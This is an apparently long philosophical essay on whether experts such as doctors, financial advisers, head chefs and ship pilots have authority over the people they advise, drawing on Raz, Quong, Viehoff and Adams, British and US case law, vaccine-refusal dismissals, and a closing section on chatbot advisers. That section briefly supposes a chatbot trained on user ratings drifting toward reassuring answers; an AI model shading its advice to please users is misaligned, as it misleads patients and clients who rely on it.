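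Estlund goes further and holds that a justification of political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view (roughly, every reasonable one). Claims that particular people are experts usually fail this test. Viehoff reports doubts about whether there is any principled way to decide which points of view are qualified. Suppose, for example, that a patient rejects conventional medicine. If her view counts as qualified, her doctor's training could never help to justify authority over her. If it doesn't, the requirement no longer protects her from the doctor's orders, yet most people would think she may refuse the tablets, however silly her reasons.

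Estlund's question is better understood as a demand for some ground beyond expertise than as an account of that ground. The head chef and the cook are equals too, but the chef can answer the question by pointing to her job and the cook's contract. The doctor can't give the patient that kind of answer, and the patient can add that it is her own body. The mother can't say that about her son's kidneys. Estlund's idea of normative consent might also apply to her. Roughly, if it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, a person who refuses may come under it anyway. It would then matter whether the mother would wrong her son by refusing to accept the doctor's authority, which is different from wronging him by leaving him untreated.

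### Duties that people already have

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong proposes a narrower version of the service conception, in which helping people do what they have reason to do justifies authority over them only where they already have a duty. The patient has excellent reasons to take her tablets, but if she has only herself to consider, she has no duty for the doctor to help her fulfil. The mother, however, has a duty to her son to see that his infection is treated.

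Viehoff gives an example that fits this proposal well. You are on a plane when another passenger has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell you how to do it. You have a duty to try to save the passenger, and the best way to do so is to follow the doctor's orders. Viehoff concludes that you ought to do what the doctor tells you because he tells you to. The doctor doesn't need to be able to judge whether you have a duty to help, and his order would not give you a good reason to save the passenger if you didn't already have one.

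Raz already requires that people be able to find out who has authority over them, and Viehoff asks how good at this they need to be. To use invented figures, suppose the mother would choose the right treatment 60% of the time on her own, a good doctor would choose it 90% of the time, and a charlatan who could be mistaken for a good doctor would choose it 30% of the time. If she has a 70% chance of picking the good doctor over the charlatan, deferring gives her a 72% chance of getting the right treatment, so she does better to defer. If she can only pick at random, her chance is 60%, the same as if she decided for herself.

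How reliably a person must identify the authority depends on how bad the alternatives are. Viehoff says that she must be more reliable at this than at judging the matter itself, and usually quite a bit more. That would be true if the charlatan were always wrong, since she would then have to pick correctly more than two-thirds of the time. But if every doctor in town were right at least 80% of the time, she could choose one at random.

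She also need not understand why the person she follows is reliable. Viehoff points out that a small child can benefit from obeying his mother simply because she is his mother, as long as mothers generally know better. But people may acquire a title or position of authority without being competent. Viehoff thinks this makes blind deference a bad policy in politics, where there is usually nobody to step in, whereas the state supervises parents to some extent. Medical licensing provides a similar check for patients who trust anyone with the title of doctor.

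A doctor's record can't settle disagreements about values, just as the adviser's couldn't settle whether it was wrong to profit from tobacco. Viehoff explains that you have to check someone's moral record with the same judgment you wanted her to correct, although you might notice that she quickly reaches the views you come to after long reflection. This is his main reason for denying that expertise can justify political authority where people's moral outlooks differ widely. Citizens would identify different experts, and none would have authority over most of them. A family can have the same trouble if the boy's mother trusts one doctor's sense of what would be best for him and his father trusts another's.

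The prior duty determines what authority could be about, but not who has it. If a paediatrician in a playground noticed that the boy was ill and began issuing orders, the mother would have the same duty to her son and might have the same reason to trust the paediatrician's judgment. Viehoff accepts that if you can just as easily identify a still more reliable expert, you have reason to treat that person as the authority instead. The family doctor would then lose her authority when a slightly better doctor opened a surgery across the road, but a job doesn't pass to someone else just because that person would be slightly better at it.

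### When may one person demand deference?

Adams brings several of these ideas together by looking at both sides of the relationship. A person who obeys makes herself vulnerable to the person she obeys, and both of them know it. Kant's neighbours may have planned their days around his regular walks, but he would not have betrayed them by staying at home, because he didn't know that they relied on him. If he had demanded that they rely on his walks, they could rightly have blamed him for missing one. Anyone who gives orders makes a demand of this sort, so Adams holds that she must also take responsibility for what follows. He argues that four conditions are each necessary for authority and together sufficient:

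1. Duty: the person receiving the commands already has a duty, and fulfilling it is important enough to defeat her right to decide for herself.
2. Precedence: she is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following her own judgment.
3. Acceptance: the person giving the commands understands and accepts that she has authority, along with the responsibility that comes with it.
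4. Trustworthiness: the person giving the commands is competent enough, and committed enough to acting for the right reasons, given how vulnerable the other person becomes by deferring.

The precedence condition is essentially Raz's test, but the duty condition restricts it much as Quong does. Adams uses this condition to deny that personal trainers and cookery teachers have authority, however desirable it may be to follow them. He allows consent to create the necessary duty, which is how employers qualify. He also thinks people can owe their deference to someone other than the person who commands them, so the mother could have a duty to follow the doctor but owe it only to her son.

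In Adams's main example, you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find unconscious hikers with critical injuries. You have a duty to help them, and your friend knows how. Adams thinks that if she also accepts responsibility for directing you and is trustworthy enough, you must do what she says regardless of your own judgment. If she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she would not be trustworthy enough. You might still learn something from her, but you should check her instructions and watch for misleading ones.

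Suppose you are hiking with two doctors who both meet all four conditions, and they give you conflicting orders. You can't have a duty to obey both. The precedence condition compares each doctor's judgment with yours, but not with the other doctor's, and even comparing the two doctors wouldn't help if they were equally good. A different kind of fact would help, such as that one of them is leading the party. So the four conditions don't seem to be sufficient, and a role or an agreement is needed to settle whose orders you should follow.

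The acceptance condition is also more demanding than it looks. Many doctors would tell the mother that the decision is hers, and a doctor who believes this has not accepted that she herself has authority. Adams considers the objection that accepting responsibility is only part of being a good authority, and replies that parents who abuse their children lose their powers over them. But a modest doctor is very different from an abusive parent. It would be odd if the mother's duties to follow instructions about her son's treatment depended on how the doctor saw her own position, unless that view affected what the doctor was telling her to do. Perhaps it does, since a doctor who leaves the decision with the mother is giving advice rather than instructions.

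### How the accounts differ over the four pairs

None of these writers discusses all four pairs, so most of the verdicts in the table apply their views to new cases.

| Source of standing | Doctor and patient | Financial adviser and client | Head chef and cook | Doctor and parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only if the patient agreed to obey | Only if the client hired him to command | Yes, within the contract | Only if the parent agreed to obey |
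| Justified practice (Hershovitz) | No, the doctor's role is to advise | No, the adviser's role is to advise | Yes, if the practice is justified | Normally no, the parent's role is to decide |
| Equality (Estlund) | Not from expertise | Not from expertise | Not from expertise, but the job may supply it | Not from expertise, but possibly if refusing would be wrong |
| Prior duty (Quong) | No | No | Over food safety, and over the rest if the contract creates a duty | Yes, over the treatment the child is owed |
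| Expertise that helps with moral duties (Viehoff) | No such duty to help with | No such duty to help with | Over food safety, with the rest depending on the job | Yes, if the parent can identify a reliable doctor |
| Four conditions (Adams) | No | No | Yes, through the contract | Yes, if the doctor meets the other three conditions |

The accounts agree about the ordinary patient and client, but for different reasons, and they would disagree if the patient or client had certain duties to other people. If the patient drove a bus, she would have a duty to her passengers, and Quong's and Adams's accounts would allow that her doctor might have authority over her. They would also allow that a financial adviser might have authority over a client who needed the money to feed her children. On the consent and practice accounts, neither duty would make a difference, because the patient and client would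 have agreed to nothing new and the professionals' jobs would be the same.

In the kitchen example, the accounts diverge if the head chef is incompetent. She still has her job and the cook still has his contract, so he must go on removing the skin. Adams's trustworthiness condition doesn't necessarily release him, because Adams holds that officials get their authority from an institution, which has to be trustworthy as a whole. A poor chef could therefore keep her authority in a well-run restaurant, but might lose it if she owned the restaurant and answered to nobody. The precedence condition doesn't release the cook either. His duty is to abide by a contract that requires him to follow the chef's orders, and he is more likely to do that if he follows them.

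The mother is the hardest case. Suppose she can't be bothered to give her son the antibiotics. She has wronged him, and his father may demand an explanation. But as with the bus driver, this may be only because she put someone at risk, and the doctor's instruction is evidence that she knew it. Now suppose the doctor misread the results and the boy was never ill. Viehoff holds that authority at least sometimes binds people even when the directive is mistaken, so if the doctor had authority, the mother may still have broken a duty to obey. It seems more natural to say that she took a reckless chance with her son's health and was lucky.

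An instruction can do more than supply evidence when several people look after the child. Suppose the boy needs a dose every eight hours, two doses close together would harm him, and his parents share the work with a visiting nurse. The doctor sets the doses for six in the morning, two in the afternoon and ten at night. As with the ban on eating after midnight, other hours would have done just as well. But once the doctor has chosen, the mother must not give the evening dose at nine because it suits her, since the nurse might arrive at ten and give another. She now has a duty to her son to keep to ten o'clock. The doctor's role also matters, because everyone looks to her to set the times and change them. If the boy's grandmother had drawn up an equally good timetable, nobody would have had to follow it unless the family had agreed to.

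This gives the doctor authority over how to carry out the boy's care, but not over every decision about him. If the boy were much more seriously ill, the doctor's record would not show whether a painful extra year of life was worth having. Adams allows that people can fulfil some duties only by directing themselves, and making this decision for the boy may be one of those duties.

The debate over Raz's account continues in *Engaging Raz* (Marmor, Brownlee and Enoch 2025), which includes Viehoff's chapter "Service and the Moral Problem(s) of Authority". The optional plural in the chapter's title suits the mother's case, which raises two problems: whether she would care for her son better by deferring to the doctor, and whether the doctor may demand that she defer.

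## What can doctors, financial advisers and other professionals do when their advice is ignored?

In British law, a competent adult may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it. In 2002 a woman known as Ms B, who depended on a ventilator and felt her quality of life was too poor to go on, asked her doctors to switch it off. They refused because they thought this would amount to killing her. Foster and Miola (2015), in *Who's In Charge*, explain that the court found the law simple, because Ms B was competent and had refused, so anyone who went on ventilating her would be committing a battery, the legal wrong of interfering with someone's body without consent. The ventilation stopped and she died. Her doctors had no power to overrule her, even though they thought she was asking them to do something wrong and not just choosing badly.

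The leading British case on what doctors must tell patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was diabetic and pregnant, and her obstetrician didn't warn her of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk because she expected most diabetic women who knew about it to ask for a caesarean, which she thought would be against their interests. Mrs Montgomery's son suffered severe injuries at birth, and the court found in her favour.

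The obstetrician gave no orders, but her reasoning resembles an argument from the normal justification thesis. She thought her patients would do better if she kept the choice from them. The court accepted that doctors are the experts on an operation's risks, but held that the patient decides which risks to run, partly on non-medical grounds, and that the doctor has an "advisory role" in that decision. It also said that percentages alone can't show whether a risk matters, since this depends on what the patient hopes to gain and how an injury would affect her life. The judgment establishes only what the law requires in one country, and the law could be mistaken about who ought to decide. But Raz could accept most of the court's reasons, because his independence condition also protects choices that people should make for themselves.

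Professional guidance discourages even mild sanctions. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, which sets standards for British doctors, requires them to respect a patient's decision and forbids them to assume that she lacks capacity because they think her decision is unwise. MDDUS's *The right to choose*, an article from a body that defends doctors in legal disputes, warns them not to express disapproval of a patient's choices. The General Optical Council's *Refusing or withdrawing consent* tells opticians that consent may not be valid if a patient agrees only because she feels pressured, so professionals who treat their advice as an order may lose the permission they need to act on it.

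A doctor can still ask why a patient isn't taking the prescribed tablets. The tablets may be making the patient dizzy, in which case the doctor could prescribe something else. The doctor is asking in order to give better advice, and the patient can decline to discuss it because she doesn't owe the doctor an explanation.

### Who decides what the options are?

Patients have the right to refuse a treatment, but they can't oblige their doctor to prescribe a different one, such as antibiotics. The General Medical Council tells doctors not to provide treatment they think won't serve the patient's needs, but to explain their reasons and discuss other options, including a second opinion.

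Doctors also have considerable control over which options a patient hears about. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had twice gone into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after he went home for the second time. His family argued that a court should decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough for a doctor to discuss. The judges held that a doctor need only discuss the treatments she considers reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, even if other responsible doctors would have discussed more.

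The family's lawyers thought this would undermine the earlier ruling, since a doctor who chooses which options to list limits the patient's choice. The judges replied that doctors would face a conflict if they had to present treatments they considered unreasonable, and that longer lists might confuse patients and encourage defensive medicine. The lawyers were right that a patient can't choose a drug he has never heard of. But a doctor who leaves a drug off the list hasn't directed the patient to go without it. If the patient had read about the drug and asked another doctor for it, he would not have disobeyed anyone. Professionals can greatly influence what people do without having practical authority over them.

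### Is dismissing a family over vaccines a penalty?

Some American paediatricians stop treating children whose parents refuse routine vaccines. *Policies Among US Pediatricians for Dismissing Patients for Delaying or Refusing Vaccination* (O'Leary, Cataldi and Lindley, 2020) examined how common this is. According to *Pediatricians often dismiss families over vaccine refusals, survey finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, 303 paediatricians answered the survey between April and July 2019. Their office had a policy of dismissing families who refused, 51% said, and 37% said they often or always dismissed them. Only 6% said the same about parents who wanted to spread the vaccines out. These self-reports don't show how many families had to find another doctor. Earlier surveys asked a narrower question, and the share of paediatricians who said they "always" dismissed families for continued refusal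 rose from 6.1% in 2006 to 11.7% in 2013.

The American Academy of Pediatrics has become more permissive about dismissing patients too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the academy advised in 2005 against discharging patients solely because a parent refused vaccines, but in 2016 called dismissal an acceptable option. LeBano, in *Parental refusal of vaccination*, adds that in its 2016 report the academy told paediatricians to keep treating such families where other doctors were scarce. MDedge quotes the academy's 2024 guidance, *Strategies for Improving Vaccine Communication and Uptake*, by O'Leary, Opel and colleagues, as saying that dismissal "can be an acceptable option".

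Whether dismissal is a penalty depends partly on why a practice does it. In *D.C.-area parents seek "vaccine friendly" doctors as practices crack down*, the journalist Mimi Montgomery (2026) interviewed Michael Hopper, a paediatrician at a Virginia practice that has recently dismissed more families. He said that the decision about vaccines belongs to the parents, but that it would be unfair to put his other patients at risk. The United States was then having its largest measles outbreak in 35 years. On this account, the practice dismisses families to protect other children.

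The test used earlier for the cancelled operation is harder to apply here. A child who can't have the measles vaccine because of an immune disorder could bring much the same risk into the waiting room as a child whose parents refused it. If the practice keeps the first child and dismisses the second, the risk of infection can't be its only reason. The practice could still fairly say that it will accept a few unavoidable risks, but not those that parents could easily remove. Hopper also said that "sometimes you have to take a stand", which suggests that his practice has motives besides protecting the waiting room.

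A practice may also hope that the prospect of dismissal will change parents' minds. Of the paediatricians who reported dismissing families for refusal, 18% said that parents often or always changed their minds and agreed to vaccinate. Using dismissal as pressure brings it much closer to a sanction, though an odd one, because it takes the doctor away from a child who didn't ignore any advice. Some clinics in the Washington area keep treating unvaccinated children because their doctors worry that the children would otherwise get no care. Sean O'Leary, who co-wrote the academy's guidance, has argued for accepting such patients, although he told the Los Angeles Times for *A Pediatricians’ Dilemma* (2025) that he understood both sides.

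Even if dismissal is sometimes a penalty, it doesn't show that paediatricians have authority over parents. A parent who leaves Hopper's practice can take her child elsewhere and go on refusing vaccines. She has failed to meet a condition for using the practice, just as if she had moved out of the area it serves. But where there is only one paediatrician for miles, parents may have to do as the paediatrician says to keep a doctor at all. That paediatrician would have much de facto authority, with no better claim to it than one in a big city. This is a good reason for the academy's exception for places where doctors are scarce.

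Some American legislators want to stop doctors from dismissing families over vaccination. The Arizona House of Representatives' bill *health professionals; patients; vaccination status* (2026) would make it unprofessional conduct to refuse care because of a patient's vaccination status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *Children's Access to Health Care Services* (2026) would forbid practices to dismiss a child because a parent refuses vaccines. WLRN's *Bill proposal targets vaccination discrimination in Florida* (2025) describes a similar proposal, and the Miami Herald reports that Florida legislators had removed such a ban from an earlier bill. None of these bills would make parents answerable to doctors for ignoring their advice, and they show that a doctor's freedom to withdraw services depends on the law.

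### Detention, fitness reports and audits

Psychiatric detention is the clearest case in which doctors can help to force treatment on someone who has refused it. The BMA (2019), the British doctors' association, treats it as an exception to the rule that adults with capacity must consent to treatment. In England and Wales, two doctors normally recommend detention under the Mental Health Act, and another professional, often a social worker, makes the application. The patient can challenge her detention before a tribunal.

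A hospital may detain a patient because of her psychiatric disorder and the risk it creates, even if she took every tablet. If she ignores her psychiatrist but stays well, it may not detain her. Refusing treatment can still affect the decision, because hospital may then be the only place where she can get treatment. The exception covers only her psychiatric disorder, so she may still refuse tablets for high blood pressure if she has the capacity to make that decision.

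Detention is mostly a use of force, as in Raz's example of locking up people with dangerous diseases. A community treatment order is more like authority. It lets a patient live outside hospital on conditions that include being available for medical examinations, and the clinician in charge may recall her to hospital if she doesn't attend. The clinician can tell the patient to do something, and can act if she doesn't do it. But Parliament gave the clinician that power, and it belongs to whoever is in charge of the patient's care.

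An occupational doctor's power usually comes from an employer. Suppose she advises a crane operator with epilepsy to change his medicine, he doesn't, and he has a seizure. She reports that he is unfit to operate a crane, and his employer, who decides which job he does, moves him to one that pays less. The loss is serious, but she would have had to write the same report if he had changed his medicine and had the seizure anyway. She would be punishing him only if she made the report harsher because he had ignored her.

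In some jobs, a doctor does more than report. An aviation medical examiner can refuse an airline pilot the certificate he needs to fly, because a regulator has given her that power. Her refusal grounds him, but it doesn't oblige him to follow her advice about losing weight.

Auditors also advise people who can ignore them. A company's directors are responsible for its accounts, and the auditor gives the shareholders her opinion of the accounts. If she advises the directors to write off £5 million that a bankrupt customer will never pay, and they refuse, she can't change the accounts. But under the International Standards on Auditing, she must modify her opinion if the accounts contain a material error. She might give a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for the problem she describes, or an adverse one if the error distorts them as a whole. Banks may then refuse to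 lend to the company.

The auditor would have had to modify her opinion even if the directors had followed all her advice and a fire had then destroyed the records she needed to check a large part of the accounts. So she isn't punishing them for ignoring her advice, though they may feel that she is. In *The Professions*, Jackson (2015) lists the usual marks of a profession, including a duty to the community that may sometimes override the duty to a client. The auditor's duty to report honestly to shareholders is similar, because the directors can't release her from it. When she tells them that she will qualify her opinion unless they correct the error, she is telling them what her job requires. She would be abusing her position if she threatened to qualify her opinion on accounts that she believed were correct.

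### Who is in charge when a pilot steers the ship?

A ship's pilot is a local expert who comes aboard to guide the ship through a harbour or channel. He gives orders about steering and speed, and the crew carries them out at once. British law describes a pilot as someone who has the "conduct" of a ship without belonging to it. But the master remains in command and may take over if he thinks the pilot is putting the ship in danger.

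The pilot directs the helmsman, who steers the ship. If the pilot tells him to turn to port, the helmsman must turn, even if he thinks he knows better, because the master has let the pilot take the conduct of the ship. If the master countermands the order, the helmsman must follow the master, although the pilot probably knows the harbour better.

The pilot's relationship with the master is harder to classify. Where the law makes pilotage compulsory, the master can't send the pilot away just because he prefers his own judgment. If he overrules the pilot without good reason and runs aground, the ship's owners and the harbour authority may demand an explanation. That makes the pilot seem like the air traffic controller discussed earlier, who could direct aircraft but couldn't discipline anyone. But the master may also have to answer for following the pilot. He remains responsible for the ship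 with a pilot aboard, so he can't defend himself simply by saying that the pilot told him to. On Owens's view, responsibility passes to the person who gives an order. Since the master keeps his responsibility, the pilot seems to be giving him very weighty advice, even while giving the helmsman orders.

In the Panama Canal, by contrast, the rules give the pilot control of the ship's navigation. Skill can't explain why he has more authority than pilots elsewhere, who may know their own waters just as well.

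### Trading for a client without commanding her

A financial adviser's mandate is the agreement that sets out what the adviser may do with a client's money. Under an advisory mandate, the adviser recommends each trade and the client approves or rejects it. Under a discretionary mandate, the adviser chooses and makes the trades within limits agreed with the client, such as a ban on tobacco shares.

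The discretionary manager has more power, and in one respect it resembles practical authority. Suppose he sells a thousand of the client's shares on Tuesday while she is on holiday. She now has to transfer them to the buyer, so he has put her under a duty she didn't know about. But he did this by dealing with the buyer in her name, not by telling her to do anything. Lawyers would say he had "authority" to sell, meaning she had authorised him to act for her. If he also tells her to spend less on holidays to have more to invest, she can ignore him.

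She also remains in charge of the arrangement. She can add airlines to the list of banned shares, or she can end the mandate, in which case he must stop trading for her. If he advises her to leave the money invested for ten years and she withdraws it after two, he may lose his fees. He can't complain that she has disobeyed him, unless she had promised to stay longer.

Under British pension law, someone who wants to give up a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000 and move the money into a more flexible scheme must first take advice from an authorised adviser. The client doesn't have to follow that advice. If the adviser recommends against the transfer and the client still wants it, the adviser may refuse to arrange it. Many do, which can make the transfer difficult. Alternatively, the adviser may warn the client, record that the client is acting against advice, and go ahead. The record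 protects the adviser if the client later complains of being misled.

### Who has to answer to whom?

When something goes wrong between an adviser and a client, the adviser usually has to explain himself. A client can sue him for negligence if his careless advice costs her money. If he is also her fiduciary, he must not secretly profit at her expense, even if his advice is good. His professional body may investigate him too. Hobbes thought that someone who asks for advice may not punish the counsellor for it, but modern law gives clients remedies against careless or disloyal advisers.

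Foster and Miola divide doctors' decisions into those made by the law, those left to the medical profession and those left to a doctor's own conscience. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can expect it to take action against her, but patients don't belong to the profession and aren't bound by its rules. Individual conscience can justify refusing a service. In Britain, for example, a doctor who objects to abortion may decline to take part in one, unless the woman's life is in danger or she risks grave permanent injury. Her refusal can seriously obstruct the patient, but it isn't a punishment, because she would refuse any woman who asked.

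Professional discipline reflects a worry about what experts might do to the people who depend on them. According to Jackson, sociologists became much more critical of the professions from about the 1960s. One of them, Terence Johnson, argued that professionals had gained unhealthy power over their clients and that the state should help to control it. Delacroix (2021), in *Professional Responsibility*, argues that clients are also vulnerable because illness, prosecution or the loss of a job can threaten their sense of who they are, and that a professional can make this worse by giving them information without listening to them. English law already requires doctors, where practicable, to discuss a patient's wishes and feelings before deciding not to attempt resuscitation. Delacroix would extend this "duty to consult" to some lawyers and teachers. Professionals would then have to answer for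 failing to hear what clients wanted, as well as for failing to tell them about risks.

Being accountable for their conduct doesn't prove that advisers lack authority. Parents must answer to the state for how they treat their children, and employers can be liable for injuries to their staff, yet both may give orders. Ordinary advisers differ because their clients have no duty to answer to them for rejecting their advice.

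Ignoring advice can still have legal consequences. Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, and the cyclist unreasonably refuses a simple operation that would have healed her leg. A court may reduce the damages the driver has to pay, because she could have avoided part of her loss. The court is deciding how much of the harm the driver should pay for. The reduction resembles a fine for ignoring the surgeon, but the surgeon gets nothing and has no say in it. The rule fits quite well with Hobbes's remark that the harm from ignoring counsel falls on the person who was advised.

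### What do patients and clients owe their advisers?

Like the life coach's client, a patient or client who has agreed to pay for advice owes the fee whether or not she follows the advice. If she refuses to pay, her adviser can demand the money, sue her for it or waive it. Darwall attributes this kind of standing to someone who has received a promise.

Honesty matters more than compliance to the quality of the advice. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has been taking her blood pressure tablets every morning when she hasn't. Her blood pressure is still high, so the doctor prescribes a stronger dose, and the patient takes it and faints. The doctor can reasonably be angry, because the lie led her to prescribe something dangerous, and she may have to explain that prescription to somebody else. She can complain about the lie even though she had no right to make the patient take the original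 tablets. If the patient had said "I'd rather not tell you", the doctor would have known to be careful. Similarly, a client who hides her debts from a financial adviser can't fairly blame him when his recommendation doesn't suit her.

People who miss appointments waste a professional's time and keep other patients waiting. A private dentist may charge for this if the patient agreed to the terms, while an NHS general practice normally can't. If a patient keeps missing appointments after several warnings, the practice may take her off its list. That could be a penalty, and perhaps a fair one, since she had a duty to turn up or cancel whether or not she followed the doctor's advice.

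A doctor can also lose money when patients ignore her. Part of the income of general practices in England has depended on how many of their patients with high blood pressure have it under control. This complicates Hobbes's picture, since the patient isn't the only one who can be worse off when he doesn't take his tablets. But the practice and the health service arrange the payment without the patient's agreement. If it gave doctors a right to complain, two patients who ignored the same advice could owe their doctors different things because the doctors had different contracts. A health service can't give doctors authority over patients' bodies by changing how it pays them.

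The NHS Constitution, an official statement of patients' rights and responsibilities in England, comes closer to suggesting a duty to follow advice. It asks patients to give accurate information, keep their appointments and follow the treatment they have agreed to, and to talk to their clinician if they find this difficult. Suppose the patient had agreed to take the tablets, and her doctor had booked a blood test to check their effects. By agreeing, she gave the doctor a reason to rely on her. If she changes her mind, she ought to say so before the test, so that nobody wastes time on it or misreads the result. But she can stop taking the tablets without the doctor's permission, because she agreed to a plan for her own treatment and didn't promise to obey.

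## Can an AI adviser have authority over the people it advises?

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure takes her questions to a chatbot instead of her doctor. She types in her readings and the medicines she takes, and it replies, "You must take one tablet every morning." Assume that its answers about her blood pressure and her savings are right far more often than her own guesses. It then has the kind of skill that made good advisers look like candidates for authority under Raz's test. But it has no job in a hospital, and it isn't clear that anyone means the "must" on her screen.

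### When should a system's answer replace your own judgment?

Raz's case carries over to AI most easily where it concerns belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) follows the philosopher Rico Hauswald in thinking that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities. On the definition Lange adopts, the chatbot is an epistemic authority for the patient if it is in a much better position than she is to find out about blood pressure, if it is able and prepared to help her, and if she correctly believes this. Other philosophers add that an epistemic authority must have beliefs of its own. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, which counts against that requirement. This doesn't prove much, since people have relied on horoscopes too. His conclusion is still plausible, because the patient wants to know whether the tablets will help her, and a reliable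 answer is just as useful to her if the chatbot has no beliefs.

Lange then considers "AI preemptionism", the view that a user should let a reliable system's output replace her own reasons for believing or doubting a claim. It rests on Raz's argument for always following a more reliable adviser, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has applied to belief. Lange thinks the argument looks even more attractive for AI than for human experts, because some specialised systems don't get tired and their results are easier to reproduce.

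He still rejects the view, because he thinks AI makes the familiar objections to it more serious. Experts don't know everything the people they advise know. Suppose the patient takes ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure, for a bad knee and doesn't think to mention it. The chatbot has been right so often that she assumes its answer allows for everything relevant. AI systems can also shape what people read, which makes it harder to discover that a system has misled them. And a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing what it rests on gives up her own reasons without gaining any new ones.

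The last objection fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which will produce an explanation if the patient asks for one. That explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer, however. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. Chatbots often warn that they may be wrong, but this helps the patient only if the warning appears more often when the answer is wrong.

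On Lange's alternative, the system's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to her own. She should defer to it by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
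4. The user has reasons of her own that it plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than Lange suggests, because a user who finds herself in none of these situations adopts the answer, as a preemptionist would have her do. His main contribution is an account of when to reopen the question. The situations he lists are where a client might find the disagreements in which she should overrule a better adviser. The ibuprofen is a reason that the chatbot didn't consider, but Lange suggests that a user can give the system the missing information and ask again, so the patient may defer after all.

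### Can the patient know that the chatbot is reliable on her question?

A good average can hide the situations on Lange's list. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot correctly answers 920 of 1,000 questions about blood pressure, while the patient would get 600 right on her own. Fifty of the questions are about people with kidney disease, and the chatbot gets only 20 of those right. If the patient has kidney disease and would still be right 60% of the time, she would do better to rely on herself, but she couldn't tell this from the chatbot's overall score of 92%.

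The reasonable inquiry that Raz requires could reveal this only if the researchers published separate results for people like her. Without such results, the chatbot might be an excellent guide for most users and still fail Raz's requirement for her. Lange thinks few current systems can easily meet his own, similar standard, which requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Narrow systems for reading medical images come close. A general chatbot has more trouble, however accurate it becomes on average, because people can ask it about anything and can't see which subjects it has been tested on.

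Lange concludes that distrust of AI can be perfectly rational. A patient is being reasonable if she won't rely on a chatbot because nobody has shown that it works for people with her condition. Her case differs from the one Kirby worried about, in which patients could escape a good doctor's authority by being unreasonable.

### Does believing the chatbot bind her to act?

Even if the patient has checked all this and believes the answer, Raz's reply about the retirement expert implies that the chatbot has no practical authority over her. Taking the tablets would have been right even if she had never asked, and the answer only helped her to see that.

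An AI adviser doesn't necessarily gain authority when people use its advice to coordinate. The family whose son needed antibiotics every eight hours could ask a chatbot to choose the times. Once the mother and the nurse are both using the timetable, the mother must not move the evening dose. She would have the same duty if the family had picked the starting hour out of a hat. Neither the hat nor the chatbot has any authority over her. She owes the duty to her son, because the nurse is relying on the shared plan.

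Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's theses to software that helps officials make decisions. He accepts the normal justification thesis for the sake of argument and looks for ways the software might fail. Many of these possible failures concern the dependence thesis. Programmers may have coded the wrong rule, a system may have learned a coincidence from its data, or its data may show who used public assistance but not who used private insurance. Cyr adds that officials can compound such errors over time, because they feel pressure to conform and try to treat like cases alike.

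Cyr also asks what a system's developers have trained it to optimise, and the patient should ask the same about her chatbot. If its developers trained it to produce answers that users rate highly, it may tend towards reassuring ones. Even a correct reassuring answer would then rest on the wrong considerations, as the doctor's prescription did when the manufacturer was paying her.

Raz's view may not excuse systems whose workings nobody can follow. He holds that people under an authority aren't supposed to go back over its reasons, but Cyr argues that fair procedure may still require an explanation. This seems right, and Raz could agree, because a client who never reopens her adviser's decisions still needs to know enough about how he makes them to decide whether to trust him.

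Cyr's more fundamental objections are to the thesis itself. He points out that people who rely on automation can become complacent and lose their skills. This is a problem for Raz that is only mild with human advisers. If years of deferring make the patient worse at judging for herself, the chatbot passes Raz's test more easily each year without improving. Raz could reply that people have reason to maintain their own judgment, and that a system that weakens it serves them less well than its score suggests.

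Cyr also thinks that in some decisions, getting the right answer matters less than reaching it ourselves, or having a responsible moral agent reach it after taking its meaning seriously. Raz's independence condition covers choices that people should make for themselves, but Cyr's point extends to choices that someone else has to make. If the patient were unconscious and nobody knew what she wanted, her daughter might have to decide whether to continue a painful treatment. On Cyr's view, even if a chatbot predicted the patient's wishes more accurately than her daughter did, it might still be the wrong kind of thing to make the decision, though it could reasonably inform the daughter's choice.

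### What would it take to issue a directive?

A user who knows what she should do but doesn't do it might benefit from treating a chatbot's output as an order, as the sleeper might with his talking alarm clock. The clock couldn't claim to bind anyone, but a chatbot's output can include the words "you are now bound to do this".

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, draw on Raz to ask what a lawmaker must be capable of, and whether generative AI could be one. Raz requires that an authority be able to communicate its directives to the people they apply to, and that those people be able to tell what it has directed without reweighing the underlying reasons. The chatbot seems to meet both conditions, since "one tablet every morning" is clear. Rabanos and Spaić add that an authority must also be able to issue directives. Many legal philosophers think this requires an intention,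 and Rabanos and Spaić conclude that current language models have no intentions.

Rabanos and Spaić also argue that law may not need an intention behind it. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief settles disputes from it and children learn it. Then a member of the tribe discovers that cats produced the sentences by jumping on typewriters, while a man copied out whatever made sense. He runs home shouting that the law is dead. Rabanos and Spaić think he is mistaken, because a text becomes law when a community uses it as law.

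The example is persuasive, but the book's rules bind the tribe because the tribe adopted them at the meeting. If one member had found the book and read it alone, its rules would not have bound her, however wise they were. The patient consulting the chatbot is in the same position, because no community has adopted its answers as rules for her.

### Can a chatbot make a demand?

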